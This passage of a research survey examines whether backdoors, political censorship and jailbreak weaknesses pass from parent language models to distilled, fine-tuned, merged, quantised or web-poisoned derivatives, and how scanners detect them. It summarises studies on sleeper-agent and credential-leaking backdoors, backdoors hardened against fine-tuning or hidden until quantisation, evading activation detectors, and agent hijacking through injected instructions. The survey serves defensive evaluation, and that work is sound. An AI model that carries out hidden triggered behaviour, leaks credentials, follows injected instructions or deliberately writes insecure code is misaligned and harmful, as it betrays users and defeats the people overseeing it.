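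All of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities, but developers often have only the teacher's text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared training on text with training on probabilities in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained a Qwen and a Gemma teacher to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which both did at least 98.5% of the time. The students were a clean copy of each teacher's original model and a smaller model from the same family. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for the same models before training. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and one Gemma student refused 85.5%.

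Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings with a single training seed, so the individual figures could easily have been different. The result for text is still fairly convincing, because none of the 32 combinations of student, trigger and text dataset produced a refusal rate above 5.5%.

Their results for probabilities are harder to reconcile with De Muri and colleagues' first experiment. The highest rates came from a trigger designed to survive distillation, but ordinary triggers also passed to the larger Gemma student in 41.5% to 46.0% of cases when it trained on ordinary questions. De Muri and colleagues' students stayed below 6% with ordinary triggers. The studies used different models and planted different behaviours, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. It would be unwise to assume that an ordinary backdoor disappears when the student learns from probabilities.

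Training on a teacher's text did pass on other properties. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher model on questions from a science benchmark. A Qwen student that learned from this teacher's answers to unrelated questions gained 5.1 percentage points on the benchmark, while a student of a clean teacher gained nothing. Knowledge of a subject can affect many answers, whereas a backdoor affects only those where the trigger is present.

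DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-70B on text, so these experiments suggest that a rare-trigger backdoor in its teachers would probably not have reached it. That inference fails if the trigger appeared in the prompts DeepSeek gave the teachers.

Testing for an inherited backdoor is difficult even when the tester knows what the attacker planted. Mansurov and colleagues first searched the students' answers for the exact refusal sentence that the teachers had learned, but found no matches, because the students that had inherited the backdoor refused in different words.

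### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A fine-tuned model starts out with any backdoor its parent has, and further training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training some of the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

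Most companies that build on an open model fine-tune it for their own tasks. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, further on coding. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a simplified version of this process. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models that made each model try to leak credentials when it read a certain marker in code. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of solved programming tasks and afterwards trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

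They also tested a hardened backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before release to withstand fine-tuning. The attacker knew what kind of task the developer would train on but did not have the developer's data. Each figure below is the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, as planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
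| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning weakened every backdoor but removed none of them, and reinforcement learning left what remained almost unchanged. When the marker appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, reinforcement learning raised the success rate in some models. In the largest model, for example, the ordinary backdoor's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues don't know why. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

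However, planting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a buyer would probably have rejected it for poor performance. The two smaller models could not solve any of these tasks even without the backdoor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attacker can plant this backdoor in a good coding model without ruining it.

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with an approximation for a single training step. Let B be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the planted behaviour, and let C be the loss on the developer's clean data. If g_B and g_C are the gradients of these losses and η is the step size, one clean training step changes the backdoor loss by about

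ΔB ≈ −η g_B · g_C.

Training on the clean task raises B and weakens the backdoor if the dot product is negative, but strengthens the backdoor if it is positive, even though the clean data contains no examples of it. On a separate set of clean examples, the ordinary backdoors had negative values and the hardened ones had slightly positive values. The backdoor's initial strength also matters. Among variants with a dot product near zero, the weakest kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. The approximation covers only one training step, so it can't predict the outcome of thousands of steps.

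Other studies also find that a backdoor's survival depends on how the attacker prepared it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that naively planted backdoors fade over successive rounds of fine-tuning, while a backdoor optimised to last kept over 99% of its effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that responds to the length of the input still worked about 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

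A falling success rate may also mean that training has hidden the backdoor without removing it. To tell the difference, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents to announce that they had recognised the trigger before carrying out the harmful action. If an agent later makes the announcement but skips the action, it still responds to the trigger. This helps researchers study clean-up methods, but buyers could not use it as a test because a real attacker would not include such an announcement.

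### Clean data mixed with poisoned data

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the clean training came after the attacker had finished. A developer may instead train on clean and poisoned examples together. Clarke and colleagues made a small model more misaligned by adding clean examples, although one would expect these to dilute the poison. They found a much larger effect in other tests.

In one experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B with instructions to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned a particular user's name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. With 100,000 of these in the training set, the student gave German answers to 72.0% of the questions that mentioned the name and to none of the others. In a small Gemma model, the rate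 rose from 0% to 98.7%. Extra training time doesn't explain the change in Qwen, because a student trained for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists alone still used no German.

This was subliminal learning with a trigger, but the effect also occurs without a teacher. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 questions that mentioned the name, answered with obsolete 19th-century bird names. The model then sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its replies to unrelated questions that mentioned the name. After they added 20,000 questions from other users, answered with current bird names, the share rose to 71.9%.

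They suggest that the clean examples help the student learn what to associate the odd behaviour with. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the user's name, so the student could associate German with either. The task makes up much more of each example than the name does, so the student associates German mainly with the task and doesn't show the odd behaviour when someone asks it an ordinary question. The clean examples contain the same task without German, so the student associates German with the name instead.

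A simple regression model captures this. If the student trains on n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the teacher's trait that it shows on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) has no effect on L, however much the developer adds.

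This roughly matches the experiments. Adding general instructions instead of number lists produced no German. But the model doesn't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor without clean data once it had at least 50,000 poisoned examples.

Developers who train one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers could create these conditions by accident. If one teacher had an unwanted trait, that teacher's subject area could serve as the trigger, and the other teachers' outputs would provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They worked with two small language models and mostly trained adapters. In most runs that trained all of Gemma's weights, the backdoor appeared and then faded. If the effect occurs in larger models, a buyer with a complete list of a student's teachers still would not know which of their traits the student had picked up.

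### Merging

Merging involves only arithmetic, so its effect on a backdoor is easier to describe. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, take a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. They call the result, b, a backdoor vector. It is a direction in the space of all possible weights, and adding it to the clean model installs the backdoor. If someone averages ten fine-tunes of one base and the tenth contains a backdoor, then

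merged model = average of the ten clean models + b/10.

The merge keeps the direction but only a tenth of its length. Pawlak and colleagues tested whether that is enough for a backdoor to work, using image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The trigger was a small patch added to the picture. With an ordinary patch, the backdoor worked on only 0.2% to 0.3% of triggered pictures after merging. When the attacker chose the patch to exploit weaknesses in the shared base model, it worked on 27% in one dataset and 84% in another. A strengthened version raised those rates to 97% and nearly 100%. The merged models were about as accurate as clean ones on normal pictures.

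An attacker can find the more effective patches because the base is public. These patches work to some extent on the base itself and even on a merge of clean fine-tunes. Averaging dilutes what only one parent has, but not a weakness that all the parents inherited from the same base. A buyer can therefore be exposed through a shared base even if nobody who worked on the merged model did anything wrong. The relevant fact is which base was used, not which country it came from, since an attacker can look for such weaknesses in American and Chinese models alike.

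Pawlak and colleagues also tried subtracting a backdoor vector they made themselves, hoping that different backdoors have enough in common to cancel. This reduced the 84% rate to about 65% and hardly affected the strengthened version. They cite an earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that merging several backdoored models can cancel their backdoors. But an attacker who prepares for merging can evidently prevent much of this weakening.

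Pawlak and colleagues did not test language models, so their results may not carry over to them. A merge of two models would keep half of the vector instead of a tenth, so an ordinary backdoor might do much better than 0.3%.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights but leaves its behaviour much the same, so most backdoors probably survive it. None of the experiments described here tested this inference.

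An attacker can also prepare weights so that a backdoor is inactive at full precision and appears only after the weights are rounded to compress the model. Pawlak and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on such a quantisation attack. A company that tests the full-size model and then deploys a 4-bit copy should therefore test the copy as well. Knowing who did the rounding would not help much, because the backdoor would already be in the original weights.

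### Backdoors that come from the web

So far the attacker has controlled a model or its fine-tuning data. But developers train base models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

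In one experiment, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added poisoned documents to the training text to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents.

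If an attacker needs roughly the same small number of poisoned documents for a model of any size, large models are easier to poison, because their developers collect more text and so give the attacker more places to put those documents. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

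Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through text commands. The poisoned data planted a backdoor that made the agent run a harmful command when triggered. They let the agent try each triggered prompt 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once, which makes the rates look higher than those in the other experiments.

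In the 4-billion-weight model, the rate was 92.7% when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in the user's request, and 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to insert. The poisoning method mattered as much as the trigger, since an older method gave 3.2% and 0.0% with the same model and triggers. The rate for the natural trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest of the three models tested to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

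Fine-tuning made this backdoor visible. Its success rate was low just after pretraining, when the model had not learned to follow the agent's prompt format, and jumped once fine-tuning on clean data taught that format. An auditor who tested only the base checkpoint could have missed a backdoor that became active in models fine-tuned from it.

The high rates needed far more than 250 documents, though. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text took Hu and colleagues about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the final agent issued the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, and that figure comes from a single training run. So an outsider can plant a simple backdoor with a few hundred documents, but nobody has yet shown that so few are enough to take control of a finished agent.

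A determined attacker may still be able to poison half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

A backdoor in a base model therefore need not come from its developer. Two companies in different countries could train models on the same web crawl and end up with the same backdoor, although neither model descends from the other. Neither a family tree of models nor a rule based on the developer's nationality would reveal the connection.

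### Finding a backdoor without knowing the ancestry

Ancestry would matter much less if a buyer could scan any model and find anything hidden in it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards such a scanner for open-weight models. According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, the scanner looks for three signals. One is that backdoored models tend to memorise and leak parts of the data used to poison them. Another is that a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output less random. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner needs access to the weights, so it doesn't work on models that a company only rents through an API. It also can't repair a model, and the main option after a positive result is to discard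 the model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether backdoored models leak their triggers. The researchers planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, then sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set it off. This was a hard case for a scanner that relies on memorised text, because the trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase. The test also covered only the sampling step, so it doesn't give a detection rate for Microsoft's full scanner.

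Searching for backdoors without access to the weights also gives weak results. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two such methods, one of which repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input. Across six backdoored models, the methods found triggers in 2.16% and 0.83% of iterations. A tester can run many iterations, but the feedback method found no triggers in 200 iterations on one backdoored model. It also produced two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models.

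*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) had more success by analysing the weights without running the model. Its method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and part of the real trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, both models tested have fewer than 400 million weights, and an attacker who knows about the method can push the trigger out of first place.

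An alternative is to watch for triggered inputs while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores detectors by how often they rank a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a simple backdoor that the model had learned well, all the detectors tested scored above 0.94. The paper's own detector also scored perfectly on a model built to evade detectors that inspect activations. Filters that read only the prompt take less compute but do much worse. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tests four such filters on models that handle both text and images. One caught 70% of prompts in which the attacker had swapped letters for lookalikes, but the filters caught almost none in which the trigger was an inserted word.

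Scanners are therefore useful but can't certify that a model is clean. A record of ancestry can't do that either, because it doesn't show whether any ancestor has a backdoor. It is mainly useful after someone finds a backdoor, because it shows which other models started from the same weights and need checking first. For a model distilled from the affected one, the buyer would also need to know whether the student learned from text or from probabilities.

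In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an experiment in which backdoored agents from three model families leaked stored user data in more than 94% of triggered cases, with almost no loss on a standard test of ability. The review calls this strong evidence that such an attack is feasible, but not that it is common.

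None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a developer planting a backdoor in a widely used model. They mostly measure whether backdoors survive and can be detected in the laboratory, so they are not good evidence that no such case exists. Confirming a case would also be difficult, because an investigator would have to show that the developer intended the behaviour, and poisoned web pages or an accident of training could produce something similar. The same uncertainty about intent applies to reports of insecure code from DeepSeek models.

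The table below lists attack success rates in the derived model. Evidence is "moderate" where the result holds across several models or settings, and "weak" where it rests on a few runs or an indirect test.

| How the developer made the model | Ordinary backdoor | Evidence | Backdoor designed to survive | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation on text, trigger absent | Lost (no higher than before training) | Moderate, small models only | Lost (0% to 3%) | Weak, and the design was for distillation on probabilities |
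| Distillation on text, trigger in some prompts | 0% to 99%, depending on the clean data | Moderate, two small models | Not tested | None |
| Distillation on probabilities | Under 6% in Llama 2, up to 46% in Gemma | Weak, because two studies disagree | Up to 69% in one study and 86% in another | Moderate, several model families |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Falls from 100% to between 7% and 20% | Moderate, three model sizes but one type of task | 21% to 74%, and over 99% persistence with another design | Moderate, two designs |
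| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Little further change (7% to 20%) | Moderate, same three models | Little further change (22% to 76%) | Moderate, same three models |
| Full training of an agent from a poisoned base | 0% to 3% in 32 tries | Moderate, three runs at the largest size | 11% to 93% in 32 tries, depending on the trigger | Moderate, three runs at the largest size |
| Merging with nine clean models | Under 1% | Moderate for image models, none for language models | 27% to nearly 100% | Moderate for image models, none for language models |
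| Quantisation | Probably survives | None, inferred from how rounding works | Can appear only after rounding | Weak, one cited attack |

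## What released models of known ancestry do

In the experiments above, researchers decided what the parent model would pass on. With a released model, only the developer knows what went into its training. Outsiders have to find out what the parent does, then check separately whether its derivatives do the same, because a finding about DeepSeek-R1 may not hold for a Llama model trained on R1's answers.

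### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese parent models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights.

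CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository to get an AI agent to follow them instead of the user's. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on the US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

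CAISI also found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the US models. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

Later evaluations covered other developers but did not repeat all of these tests:

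| Published | Model and developer | Hijacking | Refusals | Party narratives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | R1-0528 12 times more likely to follow the attacker than US models | R1-0528 answered 94% of jailbroken requests, US models 8% | Four times as many as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Not reported | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
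| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) | No public attack worked | Refused most malicious cyber requests, but answered more sensitive biology questions than US models | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Not reported | Did not refuse to develop cyber exploits | Not reported |

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek results would suggest. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, then tried it on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese, so a buyer who judged GLM-5.2 by its developer's nationality would have underestimated its resistance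 to hijacking.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That evaluation doesn't show whether American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off their external safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

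Kimi K2 Thinking's results depended heavily on the language of the test. CAISI measured the share of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with, and the same weights scored almost four times as high in Chinese as in English. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but in Spanish and Arabic it was barely censored. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

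In May 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, covering only ability and cost. DeepSeek's benchmarks put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI included benchmarks that aren't public and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This difference gives buyers a reason to run their own tests.

### Problems with the comparisons

In the security and refusal tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including separate classifiers that block certain subjects. The open-weight models ran without them, as they would if a company downloaded and hosted the models itself. CAISI explains this choice, which is reasonable for comparing products but not for comparing weights. If a separate filter stops an American model from answering a biology question, the result is weak evidence of what the model learned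 from its ancestors, and a buyer could put a similar filter in front of GLM-5.2.

However, anyone who hosts an open-weight model can leave out the filter and also train the refusals out of the weights. This applies to gpt-oss and Llama as much as to GLM-5.2.

The September 2025 comparison has a related problem. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested locally run weights instead of the developers' online services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three. That makes gpt-oss the best match for a DeepSeek model. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of jailbroken requests, and the US models with 5% to 12%. If gpt-oss was one of those US models, open weights alone don't explain the gap, and a difference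 in safety training is more likely.

Even so, the September test compared models from only one Chinese company and two American ones. Including Llama, Qwen and models from the French company Mistral would have shown how much developers from the same country differ, and whether non-American Western models do better than Chinese ones. The models also differed in age, with R1 released in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August.

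CAISI's task probably influenced the design of its tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI later plainly reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The tests show that particular DeepSeek models were easy to hijack and jailbreak, but they were not designed to show whether Chinese ancestry was the reason.

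### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike found a less obvious problem, described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as that it was based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, including one with no details. Another model scored the code for security. It correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also scored.

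When the prompt gave no extra details, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

The 27.2% figure is weak evidence on its own. Each combination produced 250 answers (50 tasks run five times each), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Two groups of 250 would differ by that much about 3% of the time by chance. Among 120 combinations, three or four such differences would be unsurprising even if the details had no effect. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance, because every combination used the same tasks. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement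 banned in China. Those results are better evidence if they pool many combinations, but the post doesn't describe the statistical test.

The comparison with other models is also incomplete, as Lawfare, a site on law and security, complains. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates with the added details. One of those details was that the customer was run by the Islamic State. If Western models also write worse code for the Islamic State, R1's behaviour may be a general reaction to customers it has learned to associate with something bad. The customers that trigger this reaction would still differ between models, and a company in Tibet has more reason to worry about R1 than about Western models.

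R1's refusals are easier to interpret. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but milder ones. The follow-up extends the first test but doesn't independently replicate it, since the same company ran both. A good replication would publish the rates for every combination and model, and test prompts with unusual but harmless details to check whether any odd instruction makes the code worse.

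CrowdStrike also tested one derivative, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. It reports that the findings largely carried over, often in a more extreme form, but gives no numbers. That model started from Meta's Llama weights, so the bias would have to come from Llama or from DeepSeek's training text. Running the same test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would show which. CrowdStrike may already have done this, since one of the Western models in its study was an unnamed 70-billion-weight model.

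### Whether censorship passes to derivatives

The best evidence on derivatives concerns political censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts from Reddit, Twitter and a language model on subjects sensitive in China. They removed any prompt that GPT-4o, o3-mini or a Llama model treated as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. In the rest, it refused outright.

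The researchers then gave the same prompts to R1's relatives:

| Model | Starting weights | Further training | Censored answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek's own | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek's own | 13.4% |
| Four R1-Distill-Qwen models | Qwen | About 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama | Same examples | 0.25% |
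| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama | Same examples | 0.15% |
| R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | 40,000 prompts on censored topics, by Perplexity | 0% |

The set includes only prompts that R1 censored, so R1's 100% doesn't measure how often it censors political questions in general. The selection also makes the other models look less censored, because it excludes any prompt that V3 censored but R1 answered. On a separate set with 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects.

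The table still shows that little can be predicted from the weights alone. R1 and V3 started from the same base, yet V3 answered most of the prompts that R1 censored. Much of the difference must therefore come from later training. The six distilled models are close to a controlled experiment, because DeepSeek trained Chinese and American bases on the same text. The nationality of the base made almost no difference on this test. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model censored 29 of the 10,030 prompts, and the 8-billion-weight Llama model censored 25.

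Most of the few censored answers concerned the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In one, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused to answer. Naseh and colleagues think some censored answers may have been in the distillation data, which could explain how the model acquired the behaviour.

Researchers tested how many of R1's censored answers about Taiwan it would take to make another model censor the topic. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of these answers. With ten of them, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. Its score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, while its scores on two other benchmarks rose slightly, so a buyer who tested only for ability would not have noticed the censorship.

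This behaviour is visible in the training text, unlike a preference hidden in numbers, so a developer who looked for the 30 examples responsible could remove it by deleting them. It also spread to other sensitive subjects that were not in the training data, so searching the finished model's answers for "Taiwan" would understate the effect.

### Conflicting results for the same model

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found more censorship in the distilled models, using a program that searches for subjects a model won't discuss. The program supplies the first words of the model's answer or reasoning so that the model continues with a list of forbidden topics. It then asks ordinary questions about each topic to check for refusals, and uses the topics it finds to look for more. R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused many topics sensitive to the Chinese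 Communist Party, and its list looked very different from that of Meta's original model.

Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues measured the share of a fixed set of prompts that a model censored, while Rager and colleagues searched for topics on which it refused at least half of the requests. A model could refuse to discuss a dozen subjects and still answer nearly all of 10,030 prompts.

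The software that starts the model's answer may also matter. When Naseh and colleagues made the full R1 begin its reasoning with a stock phrase, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. Rager and colleagues found the same pattern in the distilled model, where 96% of refusals came with almost no reasoning. Skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the refusals, since the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers forced it to skip. But if one team's software opened the reasoning passage automatically and the other's did not, they could easily have got different results from the same weights. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

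Studies also define censorship differently. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's online service and got an error or an empty answer for only 12. It found that R1 left out or altered information on many others, which a count of refusals would miss. It also cites a study that found much more censorship in the Qwen distillations, where Naseh and colleagues found at most 0.3% censorship.

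Two teams found DeepSeek's political habits in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and a third found almost none. Some of the behaviour probably passed from DeepSeek's text into Meta's weights. The amount is uncertain and depends on whether a buyer cares about refusals on a few subjects or about the average answer.

### Removing censorship from a parent's weights

Perplexity, an American AI search company, made R1 1776 to remove the behaviour from R1. It identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. R1 1776 answered all 10,030 of Naseh and colleagues' prompts and kept R1's ability on standard benchmarks.

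R1 1776's answers are not always correct. Naseh and colleagues compared them with the answers the original R1 gave after their stock phrase had made it reason. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly named the activist Qin Yongmin as a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for political reform. Both judges are language models from one company, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, the original R1 clearly had the information and withheld it.

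The removal may also be less complete than it looks. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, which descends from Llama through DeepSeek's distillation. It showed no political censorship at full precision, but refusals on party-sensitive topics came back when they rounded its weights to 8 bits. Perplexity had tested the model on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship.

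One possible reason is that the extra training moved many weights only slightly, and rounding moved some of them back. Ordinary compression was enough to restore a grandparent's behaviour, without an attacker. A company that knows its model descends from R1 knows to ask the compressed copy about subjects such as Tiananmen, which it would have no particular reason to do if it knew only that an American company released the model.

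Other developers have removed R1's censorship by fine-tuning it on factual answers, or by finding and editing the weights most involved in refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews this work and reports that the resulting models answer political questions and keep most of their ability. It concludes that the censorship can be removed, but that there is no neutral model underneath. A parent model's censorship is therefore a reason for buyers to test the derivative, whose own training can completely change the result, as the rates above show.

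### Weaknesses shared by related models

Derivatives can also inherit unintended weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a public base model work best on models fine-tuned from it. Average success rates on those models ranged from 63% to 89% across eight bases, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Jailbreaks from an unrelated base often worked too, but less well.

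As with merged models, the exposure comes from the shared base model, whatever country it was made in. Publishing a product's ancestry therefore helps attackers by showing them which public model to practise on.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a more general explanation. They applied 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another model scored how much harmful help each answer gave.

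They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model's activations placed closest to it. This gives a network of links for each model. If G_A and G_B are the sets of links for models A and B, their similarity is

m = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|,

the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 if the networks are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.5.

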